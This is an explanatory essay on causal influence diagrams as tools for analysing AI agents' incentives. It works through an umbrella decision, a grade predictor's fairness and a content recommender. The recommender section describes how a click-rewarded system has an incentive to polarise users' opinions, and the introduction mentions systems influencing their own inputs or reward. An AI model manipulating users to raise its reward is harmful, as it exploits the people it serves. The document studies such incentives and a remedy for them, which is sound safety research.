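# Causal influence diagrams and the boundary between an agent and its environment

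## How a graph represents a decision

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph that represents a decision. Each node stands for a variable, which can be a fact about the world, a choice an agent makes, or a quantity the agent tries to maximize. The agent can be a person, a firm or a piece of software. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first influences the second. An arrow from a fact to a choice means that the agent knows the fact when it chooses. Following the arrows never leads back to the same node, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph.

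Decision analysts used earlier versions of these diagrams to advise people. AI safety researchers now use them to work out which parts of its environment an AI system has reason to observe and which it has reason to influence. These sometimes include the system's own inputs or reward. Drawing a diagram requires first deciding which variables the agent chooses and which belong to its environment. This division is called the agent-environment boundary, and it is much harder to draw for a program that can modify the computer it runs on than for a person with an umbrella.

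### An umbrella and a forecast

Someone leaving home must decide whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.3, and the forecast is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry days. Taking the umbrella is worth 6 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* treats a closely related problem, about a holiday-maker with a long-range forecast, as the prototype of a decision under uncertainty.

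The diagram has four nodes. Rain and Forecast are chance nodes, variables that the environment sets. Umbrella is a decision node, whose value the agent chooses. The fourth is a utility node, a numerical variable whose expected value the agent maximises. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximises their expected total. Arrows run from Rain to Forecast, from Rain to the utility node and from Umbrella to the utility node. Rain stands for weather already on its way, since an afternoon shower cannot cause a morning forecast. A fourth arrow, from Forecast to Umbrella, is an information link, which means that the agent has seen the forecast when choosing. No arrow runs from Rain to Umbrella, because the agent cannot see the weather in advance.

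A policy specifies the agent's choice, or the probability of each choice, for every possible observation. With two possible forecasts and two possible choices, there are four deterministic policies.

| If the forecast is rain | If the forecast is dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| take | take | 6 |
| leave | leave | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| take | leave | 0.38 × 6 + 0.56 × 10 = 7.88 |
| leave | take | 0.14 × 10 + 0.62 × 6 = 5.12 |

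The forecast is for rain on 38% of days, made up of 24% when it rains and 14% when it doesn't. On those days the chance of rain is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, so taking the umbrella is better than leaving it, which is worth only 3.68. On the other 62% of days the chance of rain is below 0.1, and leaving the umbrella is worth 9.03. Following the forecast is therefore worth an average of 7.88, and no mixture of the four rules can beat the best of them.

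Deleting the information link forces the person to decide without the forecast. The weather, the forecaster and the person's tastes stay the same, but only the policies in the first two rows of the table remain. The better of these earns 7, which is 0.88 less than the best policy with the link. Decision analysts call this difference the value of information of the forecast.

### Equations behind the arrows

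The arrows do not show how strongly one variable influences another, or in what way. To specify this, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) starts from Judea Pearl's structural causal model, a set of equations with one for each variable in the graph. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the modeller left out. The noise terms are independent of one another and are the only source of randomness, so fixing their values determines every variable. In the umbrella problem, Rain equals its noise term, which is "wet" with probability 0.3. Forecast equals Rain if its own noise term is "right" (probability 0.8) and the opposite of Rain otherwise.

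An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Suppose a prankster breaks into the forecaster's website and makes it show rain. Someone who sees the forecast but doesn't know about the prankster should put the chance of rain at 0.63, while someone who does know should keep it at 0.3, because the forecast no longer depends on the weather. A soft intervention replaces the equation with another that has the same inputs, as when the forecaster buys a better computer and is right 95% of the time.

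Nobody can write down a decision node's equation before the agent has decided, so Everitt, Carey and colleagues leave it blank. Their structural causal influence model consists of a CID, an equation for every node except the decision, and a probability distribution over the noise terms. The agent's policy is the missing equation, and adding it produces an ordinary structural causal model in which every question about interventions has an answer. For example, if the person follows the forecast and the prankster always shows rain, the person always carries the umbrella and averages 6. If the prankster always shows dry weather, the person never carries it and averages 7.

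For most questions, probabilities would be enough without equations. Equations are necessary for counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened on the same occasion had something been different, and some of the incentive concepts that researchers define on CIDs are counterfactual. Suppose that it rained and the forecast was right. Would the forecast also have been right had the day been dry? With the equation above, the answer is "certainly", because a single noise term determines whether the forecast is right, whatever the weather. If wet days and dry days instead have separate, independent noise terms, the answer is "with probability 0.8". Both versions reproduce the 80% record exactly, so nobody could distinguish between them from a record of forecasts. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed this kind of hybrid model in 2002, under the name functional influence diagram,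 but objected in the same year to requiring such equations. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) reports Dawid's objection that they force a modeller to specify relationships about which the modeller may know nothing, and that the arbitrary choice can change the answer.

### Reading dependence off the graph

Much of the appeal of these diagrams is that an analyst can often use them without numerical values. The analyst instead uses d-separation, which tests whether one variable can give any information about another once certain variables are known. The test examines the paths between the two variables, which can follow arrows in either direction, and only three patterns of arrows matter.

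In a chain A → B → C, A and C are dependent until someone observes B. Shachter's example is a stock price yesterday, today and tomorrow. If yesterday's price affects tomorrow's only through today's, then anyone who knows today's price can ignore yesterday's when predicting tomorrow's.

A fork, A ← B → C, behaves the same way as a chain, but for a different reason: the outer variables share a cause. When companies bid for a contract, for example, its value influences all the bids, so each bid is separate evidence about that value. A company that wins has learned that everyone else thought the contract was worth less, so its own estimate was probably too high. For years, the accepted model of bidding confused this fork with a chain, implicitly assuming that a company which knows its own bid learns nothing more about the contract's value from its rivals' bids. According to Shachter, analysts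 found the mistake in 1971, after it had cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars in leases on the Gulf Coast.

In a collider, A → B ← C, by contrast, the two causes are independent until someone observes their common effect or something downstream of it. For example, a guest in a friend's house starts to sneeze and suspects a cold. The guest then notices scratches on the furniture, which suggest a cat. A cold now seems less likely, because an allergy could explain the sneezing. Before the sneeze, the scratches had no bearing on whether the guest had a cold.

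A set of observed variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in the set, or a collider whose middle node and all of that node's descendants are outside the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the set whatever probabilities the modeller assigns. If some path stays open, almost all choices of probabilities make the two variables dependent, but a particular model may be an exception. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a stronger claim than drawing one, since an arrow means only that there may be an influence.

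The umbrella diagram has a fork at Rain, with Forecast on one side and the utility node on the other. The person does not observe Rain, so the path is open and the forecast can be useful. If the person could reliably see the coming weather, the diagram would have an information link from Rain to Umbrella, and the path would be closed. The forecast would then be worthless, regardless of its accuracy, the climate or how the person feels about getting wet.

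### Arrows that are not causes

None of this requires the arrows to be causal, and for most of the history of influence diagrams they were not. Ronald Howard and James Matheson, who helped to invent the diagrams in the mid-1970s, wanted a replacement for decision trees, which have a separate branch for every combination of choices and events and so quickly become too large to draw. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), which had circulated since the early 1980s, presented the diagram as a description formal enough for a computer and simple enough for people with no technical training. The diagrams were slow to gain acceptance outside decision analysis. *Influence diagrams – historical and personal perspectives* (Pearl, 2005) attributed their mild early influence to a lack of formal foundations, including an explicit account of which variables are independent of which.

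In 1986 Shachter published an algorithm that solves an influence diagram by removing its nodes one at a time. Applying it to the umbrella problem shows how little finding a good policy depends on causation. The algorithm can remove a chance node only when the node's sole child is a utility node. Rain has two children, so the algorithm first reverses the arrow between Rain and Forecast, using Bayes' rule to compute the chance of rain given each forecast. It then averages over Rain, which gives an expected utility of 6 for taking the umbrella under either forecast, and 3.68 or 9.03 for leaving it, depending on the forecast. It picks the larger value for each forecast and averages over the forecasts to get an expected utility of 7.88.

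Halfway through, the algorithm has produced a diagram with an arrow from Forecast to Rain. This is a valid ordinary influence diagram, because arrows into chance nodes represent probabilistic dependence, which runs both ways. The reversed diagram yields the same probabilities and the same best policy as the original. However, it would mislead an analyst who read it causally to find out whether the person has reason to doctor the forecast. Under that reading, setting the forecast to "dry" lowers the chance of rain to about 0.1 and raises the person's expected utility to 9.03. In reality, the chance of rain stays at 0.3, and the expected utility of a person who doctors the forecast and then relies on it falls from 7.88 to 7. Whether an agent has reason to influence something depends on the effects of intervening, and a diagram whose arrows represent only dependence can give the wrong effects.

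A diagram can also omit an arrow that matters. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994), which introduced a class of diagrams under the name "causal influence diagram", describes a bet on a fair coin. If the modeller leaves out the coin and draws only the bet and whether the bettor wins, no arrow between the two is necessary, because the chance of winning is one half either way. Yet on any given toss, changing the bet changes whether the bettor wins, and the diagram doesn't show this influence.

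They fixed this by requiring that no decision can affect a node once the values of its direct predecessors are fixed. The coin diagram fails this test until the arrow is added, but the reversed umbrella diagram passes because a decision about an umbrella changes neither the weather nor the forecast. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues therefore require every arrow between facts in their CIDs to be causal, including arrows among variables that the agent's decision cannot affect. This stricter rule lets an analyst ask about an intervention on any node without first inventing a decision that would carry it out.

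It is not always clear what such an intervention means. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter consider testing whether wealth makes a person happy by giving the person a large sum of money and telling them it is stolen. For someone who does not care where money comes from, this directly affects only wealth. For most people it also directly affects happiness. One must therefore already know a good deal about causes to know that an intervention directly affects only its target. Heckerman and Shachter responded by defining causes relative to a list of available decisions, so that a person's sex might be a cause of breast cancer with respect to a change of chromosomes at conception but not with respect to surgery at birth. The literature on AI incentives has mostly followed Pearl's simpler approach, but the same problem arises whenever a diagram contains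 a node such as race or gender and somebody proposes to "set" it.

### From advice to prediction

Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe their contribution as a reversal of perspective. A decision analyst draws the diagram for a client, fills in the client's beliefs and preferences, and computes what the client should do. In their work, the decision-maker is a machine-learning system, the utility node is the objective its designers train it on, and the analyst wants to know what the system will do if training succeeds. Earlier authors used d-separation to find information links they could delete, because a smaller diagram is quicker to solve. Someone studying a trained system is interested in the links that remain, because the system may have learned to use them.

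Using a diagram to forecast behaviour requires an assumption that using it to give advice does not. An adviser can recommend the best policy to a client who would never have found it alone, but a forecast based on the best policy is right only if the system comes close to following it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic. They defend the assumption on the grounds that behaviour moves towards perfect rationality as intelligence increases. That seems a fair reason to treat a diagram as a warning about capable systems, but a weaker reason to trust it about any particular system at a particular stage of training. The analyst must also know the diagram, which is far easier for a designer who has chosen the objective and the inputs than for an outsider.

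The formalism is in current use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines CIDs in almost the same terms to study systems that know more than the people who question them, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) builds on structural causal influence models and their extension to games with several agents. Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021) released *PyCID*, a Python library in which a user lists the nodes and arrows of a diagram and attaches probabilities to them. The library computes optimal policies and the effects of interventions, and it checks from the graph alone which incentives are possible. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), its functions cover questions about observations and interventions, the lower two levels of Pearl's hierarchy, whose third level is counterfactuals.

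### Where the utility nodes belong

Everything so far takes the utility node and its arrows as given. Modellers place them by judgement, and often assume for convenience that total utility is a sum of separate parts. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) proposes a rule for making these choices.

The conditional value of x given y is what x adds once y is in place: u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y). The causal Markov condition for value requires that, once a variable's direct effects are fixed, the value it adds does not depend on anything else except possibly its own causes. This mirrors a standard principle about probability, in which a variable's direct causes screen it off from everything except its own effects. In Vassend's phrase, probability flows downstream and value flows upstream. If the condition holds, total utility is the sum of one term per variable, u(X | direct effects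 of X). The diagram then has a utility node for each variable whose term is not zero, with arrows into the node from that variable and from its direct effects.

Vassend sets one requirement, value sufficiency: the graph must include every effect that any two of its variables share. The four-node umbrella diagram fails this requirement because it has no node for getting wet, which is a shared effect of rain and leaving the umbrella at home. With a wetness node added, the utility can be split into separate values for wetness and the umbrella. Staying dry is worth 10, getting wet is worth 0, and carrying the umbrella subtracts 4. Wetness and the umbrella each get a utility node, but rain doesn't, because it matters to this person only through its effect on whether they get wet.

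Vassend gives the example of a doctor considering an antibiotic. The drug affects symptom relief and the chance of an adverse reaction, which in turn affect the patient's length of stay and welfare. Each of these four outcomes has a utility node, but the antibiotic and a risk factor for the adverse reaction do not. If doctors discover another effect that two of the variables both cause, they need to revise only those two variables' terms in the utility function.

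The condition is a standard for preferences, and Vassend derives it from assumptions that not everyone will accept. One of them is close to causal decision theory, the view that an act's value lies in what it brings about. Applying the condition also requires a causal graph and a list of valued variables, so the modeller still has to use judgement, but at the earlier stage of choosing these inputs. In a trained AI system, the arrows into the utility node depend on what the designers wrote into the reward, sensible or not, and a diagram meant to predict the system has to include those same arrows. The condition looks more useful to designers who are still choosing an objective and want to know whether they have left out an effect they care about.

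## A grade predictor: what a system has reason to observe and respond to

A university wants a model that predicts applicants' grades, to help it decide whom to admit. It wants accurate predictions but does not want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. Everitt, Carey and colleagues use this example to separate two questions that have opposite answers for race: whether observing a fact would improve a trained system's performance, and whether the system's output depends on that fact.

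In the diagram, race influences which high school an applicant attended, the school influences the applicant's education, and education influences the university grade. The decision node, the predicted grade, has information links from high school and gender but not from race. The utility node, accuracy, has arrows from the university grade and the predicted grade. Gender has no other arrows, so in this model it does not affect the applicant's school or university grade.

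Suppose students either pass or fail, and a correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Two racial groups, A and B, apply in equal numbers. In group A, 70% of students went to good schools, compared with 30% in group B. In both groups, students from good schools pass 90% of the time and students from other schools 20% of the time. The pass rate is therefore 69% in group A, 41% in group B and 55% overall.

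| What the predictor observes | Best rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| school, with or without race | "pass" for good schools, "fail" for others | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85 |
| race only | "pass" for group A, "fail" for group B | 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.64 |
| neither | "pass" for everyone | 0.55 |

### Which observations are worth having

An observation is material if deleting its information link lowers the highest expected utility any policy can reach. High school is material because accuracy drops from 0.85 to 0.55 without it. Gender is immaterial because accuracy is 0.85 with or without it.

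Whether an observation is material depends on the numbers in the model, but an analyst can sometimes rule out materiality from the graph alone. An observation is requisite if it is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and all the other observations. High school is requisite because the path through education and grade to accuracy is open. Gender is nonrequisite because its only path to accuracy runs through the prediction, and conditioning on the prediction blocks that path. A nonrequisite observation is immaterial whatever probabilities the modeller assigns.

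A variable that the system does not yet observe can also have value of information, as the forecast did in the umbrella problem. The graph test is to add an information link from the variable to the decision and check whether the variable is then requisite. The variable must not be a descendant of the decision, because the new link would create a cycle. Race fails this test when the predictor observes the school, because the school blocks the path from race to the grade. In the table, accuracy stays at 0.85 when the predictor observes race as well as the school. If the university hides the school from the predictor, the path opens, and observing race raises accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64, so race has a value of information of 0.09.

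### Responding to race without observing it

A policy responds to a variable if, in at least one possible case, intervening on the variable would change the decision. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The policy stays fixed during the intervention, so the agent cannot adapt it to the change. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, who explain these concepts in a post on the Alignment Forum, call this a post-policy intervention.

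When the predictor observes the school, only the rule in the first row of the table reaches 0.85. Checking whether this rule responds to race requires an equation for the school. In the simplest one, 30% of applicants would attend a good school whichever group they belonged to, 30% would not attend one in either case, and 40% would attend one only if they belonged to group A. Changing the race of someone in that last 40% changes their school and therefore the prediction. Under other equations with the same attendance rates, the share of applicants whose school depends on race can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. It cannot be zero because the two groups' rates differ. Every optimal predictor therefore responds to race, even though observing an applicant's race as well would not improve its predictions.

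The minimal reduction of a graph is the graph without the information links from nonrequisite observations. The graph allows a response incentive on a variable if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from that variable to the decision. Here the reduction removes the link from gender and keeps the one from high school. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the graph allows a response incentive on race but not on gender.

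Hiding the school from the predictor removes the response incentive on race, because no directed path now leads from race to the prediction. It also raises race's value of information from zero to 0.09 and lowers accuracy by 0.30. The change may not last. Everitt, Carey and colleagues warn that a system can gain access to a sensitive attribute through unanticipated correlations. For example, if the university later added applicants' postcodes and these reflected race, the predictor would have reason to use them.

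### Counterfactual fairness

Response incentives matter for fairness because of a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if changing the attribute would not change the probability of any decision, for any applicant. In symbols, for every decision d, every set of observations o and every pair of values a and a′,

Pr(D<sub>a′</sub> = d | o, a) = Pr(D = d | o, a),

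where D<sub>a′</sub> is the decision that the policy would have made had the attribute been a′. The optimal grade predictor violates this. It predicts "pass" for any applicant from group A who attended a good school. Had the same applicant belonged to group B, the chance of a good school, and so of a "pass", would have been at most 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. This is stronger than showing that unfairness is possible. Kusner and colleagues had shown that a policy can be counterfactually unfair only if a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision. In the original diagram, both race and gender have such a path, but only race has a response incentive. A badly trained predictor might predict lower grades for women,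 but a better one could ignore gender without losing accuracy. A predictor that ignored every effect of race would be less accurate, so more training makes the problem worse.

Some would reply that counterfactual fairness is too strict. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) recounts the dispute over graduate admissions at Berkeley, which rejected women more often than men because women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Gender influenced the outcome, so the process was counterfactually unfair. Silvia Chiappa has argued that the college still did not treat women unfairly, since applicants chose their departments freely, and that we should measure only the effects along objectionable paths. Applicants have much less choice about their high school. Whether a school is a legitimate reason for a prediction is a moral question that we cannot answer from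 the diagram.

### Unfairness that training adds

The predictor passes on a disparity that already existed among students and also enlarges it. The pass rates of the two groups differ by 0.28, but the optimal rule predicts "pass" for 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 0.40.

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, call the difference between the two gaps "introduced total variation". For the grade predictor, it is 0.12. In their own, more extreme example, a model uses job applicants' degree subjects to predict whether they will pass a test. Among the men, 80% studied mathematics and 20% statistics, and the figures are reversed for women. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates for men and women differ by only 0.012. But a predictor that maximises accuracy predicts that every mathematician will pass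 and every statistician will fail, so its predicted pass rates for men and women differ by 0.6.

They establish when a graph allows this to happen under every optimal predictor. If the designers may choose any loss function (the measure of error that training minimises), the condition is that at least one requisite input is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. This is easy to meet, and the grade predictor meets it. The condition is stricter if the loss makes it optimal to report the expected outcome given the inputs, as squared error and cross-entropy do. Then the attribute must also be absent from the inputs and remain d-connected to the loss once the inputs are known, which is the graph test for value of information. Race fails this test when the school is observed. A grade predictor trained on squared error would output 0.9 or 0.2 depending on the school, and its average outputs for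 the two groups would be 0.69 and 0.41, exactly matching their pass rates.

Under such a loss, designers can therefore always remove the incentive to introduce a disparity by giving the predictor the sensitive attribute. This counts against the common policy of keeping such attributes out of the data. Ashurst and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a music course on which men and women have equal aptitude and do equally well in the final test. An earlier test is biased, because all men of high aptitude pass it but only 90% of such women do. A predictor that sees only the early test gives men an average score 0.04 higher than women, although the outcomes it learned from show no gap. If it also sees gender, it can correct for the bias, and the gap vanishes. Scores for women who failed the early test rise from about 0.10 to 0.14. Scores for women who passed it drop from 0.905 to 0.903, because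 a pass is slightly weaker evidence of aptitude in a woman, and these women may well object. The remedy can also fail if the university uses a cut-off to turn the scores into yes-or-no decisions, since that amounts to maximising correct answers again.

Comparing overall gaps can miss some of what training does. Suppose reviewers scoring CVs value mathematics and statistics degrees equally at 5, but unfairly add 1 for men and subtract 1 for women. Men hold 80% of the mathematics degrees and women 80% of the statistics degrees. A model given only the degree learns to score mathematics at 5.6 and statistics at 4.4. The overall gap between men and women shrinks from 2 to 0.72, so the model looks like an improvement. However, it penalises statisticians, which no reviewer did. Ashurst and colleagues therefore also compare effects along particular paths. The effect of gender through degree is zero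 in the reviewers' scores and 0.72 in the model's.

### What a graph can prove

Carey's thesis defines two properties these tests can have, soundness and completeness. A test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, the incentive is absent from every model with that graph. It is complete if it rules out the incentive whenever the graph alone is enough to do so. Proving completeness therefore requires showing that whenever the test does not rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it. For a single decision, the tests for materiality, value of information and response incentives are both sound and complete. The same is true of Ashurst and colleagues' condition for arbitrary losses, but they prove only soundness for the stricter condition.

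Soundness follows fairly directly from d-separation, but completeness does not, because an observation can be informative without being useful. If 60% of students from the weaker schools passed instead of 20%, an applicant's chances would still depend heavily on their school. But the best prediction would be "pass" for everyone, with an accuracy of 0.75, so hiding the school would not make predictions worse. Nielsen and Jensen overlooked this distinction in an attempted proof in 1999. To prove completeness, one has to construct, for each graph, a decision problem in which the observation is useful.

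When the open path from the observation to the utility node contains no colliders, a coin toss is enough to show that the observation can be useful. The variables along the path copy the result of the toss, and the agent earns 1 for naming it correctly. The agent always earns 1 if it sees the observation and averages 0.5 if it doesn't.

Colliders need a more complex arrangement, which works like a simple cipher. Two coins are tossed, and the agent sees the first coin and a signal that shows whether the two match. It earns 1 for naming the second coin, which it can work out from the two observations together. The signal alone doesn't help it guess, so hiding the first coin cuts the expected reward to 0.5. Longer paths use more coins and more signals.

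A graph can therefore rule out an incentive, but it cannot establish that one exists. It is still unclear how often a possible incentive is real. Ashurst and colleagues generated random models with six variables, 1,000 for each of their two conditions. Training introduced a disparity greater than 0.01 in 20% of the models that met the first condition and 16% of those that met the second. Random models may not resemble real admissions, but given these results, a positive finding seems best treated as a reason to look further.

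Carey hopes for a general theorem, perhaps like the known result that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models. The example with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.6 suggests that such a theorem would have to be weaker, at least for pass-or-fail predictions. Knowing the school still doesn't improve the prediction after changing every probability in that example slightly, so the exceptions are not rare coincidences.

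The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is. Carey notes that they are most useful to someone who knows what causes what but not by how much. A university with plenty of experimental data could measure its predictor's unfairness directly.

### Several decisions

Each grade prediction is a single decision, whereas a robot or a trading program makes a series of decisions, each affecting what it sees later. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision tests to such systems. An analyst can treat the agent's entire policy as one decision, but then cannot tell which of the smaller decisions an incentive belongs to. The analyst can instead test one decision while holding the others fixed. This is questionable for value of information, because an agent that gains an observation for one decision may want to change its other decisions too.

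The second approach is easier to defend for response incentives, which already assume a fixed policy. Carey's thesis shows that one can replace all the other decisions with chance nodes and apply the single-decision test to the one that remains. If the test rules out a response incentive there, none exists, whatever policy the agent follows at the other decisions. If the test does not rule one out, the answer may depend on that policy. Carey's example is a combination lock that opens at 9-9, where the second dial is worth setting to 9 only if the first is already there.

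van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, go further for value of information. They assume sufficient recall, also called solubility: one can work out the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules the agent followed at earlier ones. An agent that remembers everything satisfies this, and so does one that forgets only what has stopped being useful. The test deletes nonrequisite information links one at a time. Deleting one can make another nonrequisite, so the process continues until none are left, and the order makes no difference. Nilsson and Lauritzen had shown in 2000 that a chance node whose link disappears has no value of information. The new result is that if the link survives, the node has positive value in some model.

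The proof needs a new construction because later decisions can make an earlier observation unnecessary. Suppose an agent sees a coin, makes a first choice, sees the coin again, and earns a reward of 1 if its second choice correctly names the side showing. It could do just as well without the first look.

Van Merwijk and colleagues give the second choice a task of its own so that the first look matters. In a simple version, the first choice determines which of two hidden random bits the agent will see, bit 0 or bit 1. For the second choice, the agent names a position and a value. It earns 1 if the value at that position is correct, and another 1 if the position matches the coin (0 for heads, 1 for tails). An agent that sees the coin before the first choice looks at the matching bit and earns 2. One that sees it only before the second choice sometimes has to guess, and averages 1.75 at best.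 The full proof builds a tree of such tasks, with one for every later decision that might otherwise let the agent do as well without the first look.

They apply the test to a machine that receives an order from a person at each step, and find that every order can carry valuable information about the reward. Their theorem does not cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions, where the test can indicate value when there is none. For example, if an agent has to make the same choice twice, the test indicates that remembering the first choice is valuable, but the agent can do without the memory by planning to choose 1 both times.

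### Decision-makers who forget

Remembering a past decision is valuable when the decision contains information that the agent has since lost. For example, someone might see a coin land, write a note, forget how the coin landed, and later have to name the result. Having the note lets them be right every time instead of half the time. This violates sufficient recall because how to read the note depends on the rule for writing it.

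Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, study graphs of this kind. They prove that every observation in a graph, including the memory of a past decision, is material in some model if three conditions hold throughout the graph:

- Every decision has a directed path to the outcome.
- Every observation is d-connected to the outcome, given the decision it informs and that decision's other observations.
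- Every observation remains informative about the outcome even to someone who knows all the other decisions and observations, along with any decisions that these determine. For the memory of a past decision, this knowledge excludes anything that the agent saw only when making that decision.

The note meets all three conditions. The person saw the coin only when writing the note, so the coin does not count as known, and nothing else reveals how it landed. A choice the agent makes without observing anything fails the third condition, because it has no inputs and so counts as determined from the start. The agent can fix such a choice in advance and does not need to remember it.

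The theorem does not cover every graph. The strongest known test for forgetful agents, which Lee and Bareinboim published in 2020, is sound and has several conditions. Carey and colleagues showed that one of these is necessary, and left open in July 2024 whether the others are. Their constructions fail when an agent can use its decisions to pass itself a fact it would otherwise forget. For example, it might make two decisions match if a coin shows heads and differ if it shows tails. Neither decision alone reveals the coin, but an agent that observes both at a later decision can recover it, so it doesn't need the observation that the proof was meant to make necessary.

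## A content recommender: what a system has reason to influence

The grade predictor has no influence on the grades it predicts, but the posts a content recommender shows can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on later. Everitt, Carey and colleagues use a content recommender to ask which parts of its environment a system has reason to influence. The recommender's designers reward it for clicks and want it to match posts to each user's interests. They do not want it to polarise users so that their clicks become easier to predict, a danger the computer scientist Stuart Russell has raised about social media.

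In the diagram, the decision node is the choice of posts. Its only information link comes from a model of the user's original opinions. The original opinions and the posts influence the user's later opinions. The later opinions and the posts then influence clicks, which are the utility node.

Suppose the recommender shows each user one kind of post for a month, and its reward is the click rate at the end of the month. Every user starts out moderate. Plain posts leave users moderate, and polarising posts make them extreme.

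| Click rate | Plain posts | Polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate user | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Extreme user | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The recommender earns 0.5 from plain posts and 0.8 from polarising ones, so the optimal policy is to polarise everyone. Moderate users click less on polarising posts than on plain ones, so polarising posts earn more only because they change the user.

### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by choosing the variable's equation as well as its own policy. In symbols, X has positive value of control if

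max<sub>π</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[U] < max<sub>π,g</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[U<sub>g</sub>],

where π ranges over policies and g over soft interventions on X.

In the example, the user's later opinion has no value of control, because the posts already determine it completely. If polarising posts made only half of users extreme, the recommender would earn 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 by showing them, which is still more than it would earn with plain posts. A recommender that could set opinions directly would make everyone extreme and earn 0.8, so the value of control would be 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

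A graph allows positive value of control for a variable if and only if the graph's minimal reduction contains a directed path from that variable to a utility node. In the recommender's diagram, every node except the decision meets this condition, including the user's original opinions, which the recommender cannot affect because they come before its decision. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that such a broad concept overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy. A chess program would always benefit from its opponent resigning immediately, even if it had no way to make that happen.

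### Instrumental control incentives

An agent has an instrumental control incentive only on variables that it can affect and that in turn affect its utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the idea by imagining two copies of the agent's decision, one that affects the world only through the variable and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if changing only the first copy would change the agent's expected utility.

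The formal definition uses a nested counterfactual, a counterfactual inside another. Let X<sub>d</sub> be the value that X would take if the decision were d. Then U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> is the utility that results when X takes this value while everything else follows from the decision the agent actually makes. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, for an agent that has observed o, if every optimal policy π satisfies

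E<sub>π</sub>[U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> | o] ≠ E<sub>π</sub>[U | o]

for some decision d. Everitt, Carey and colleagues leave the words "for some d" implicit, but *Reasoning about Causality in Games* states them. They matter, because choosing the d that the agent chooses anyway never makes a difference.

In the example, the optimal policy shows polarising posts and has a click rate of 0.8. Let d be "plain". The user still sees polarising posts but keeps the moderate opinion that plain posts would have produced, and the click rate falls to 0.4. The two sides differ, so the incentive is present. Switching from plain to polarising posts raises the click rate by 0.3, because the change of opinion adds 0.4 and the posts themselves subtract 0.1.

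The definition requires only that the two expectations differ, so an incentive can be present on something that the agent leaves alone. Suppose extreme users click on polarising posts at 0.45 instead of 0.8. Plain posts are now optimal, at 0.5, and nobody becomes extreme. But if the user saw plain posts while holding the extreme opinion, the click rate would be 0.6, so there is still an instrumental control incentive on opinion. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed a different test, also described by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, which is whether the agent would act differently if its decision could not affect the variable. It would with the original numbers, because plain posts are better for a user who stays moderate, but not with the altered ones. This test seems closer to what people mean by manipulation, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects instrumental control incentives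 to a definition of intention.

### What a path can and cannot show

A graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. In the recommender's diagram, the only nodes that meet this condition are the user's later opinions and the utility node itself, the user's clicks.

The proof that the test is sound has two cases. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, the decision does not affect X, so X<sub>d</sub> equals X. If no directed path leads from X to the utility node, changing X does not change the utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal, whatever equations the modeller chooses.

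To prove completeness, Carey, Langlois and colleagues construct a model for any graph that has such a path. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. Setting X to the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0 reduces the utility to 0.

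As with the grade predictor, a path shows only that the incentive is possible. If extreme users clicked at the same rates as moderate ones, 0.5 and 0.4, the recommender would have no incentive involving opinion. Determining whether the incentive exists would require collecting click rates.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Posts influence a user's opinions, which in turn influence clicks. Designers can do little about the first influence, but they can change the reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose training a separate model to predict how often a user with the original opinions would click, and rewarding the recommender for those predicted clicks. The new utility node has arrows from the posts and from the model of original opinions, but none from the later opinions. The recommender still has an incentive to find posts that people like, because these raise predicted clicks. In the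 example, it expects a reward of 0.5 from plain posts and 0.4 from polarising ones, so it chooses plain posts.

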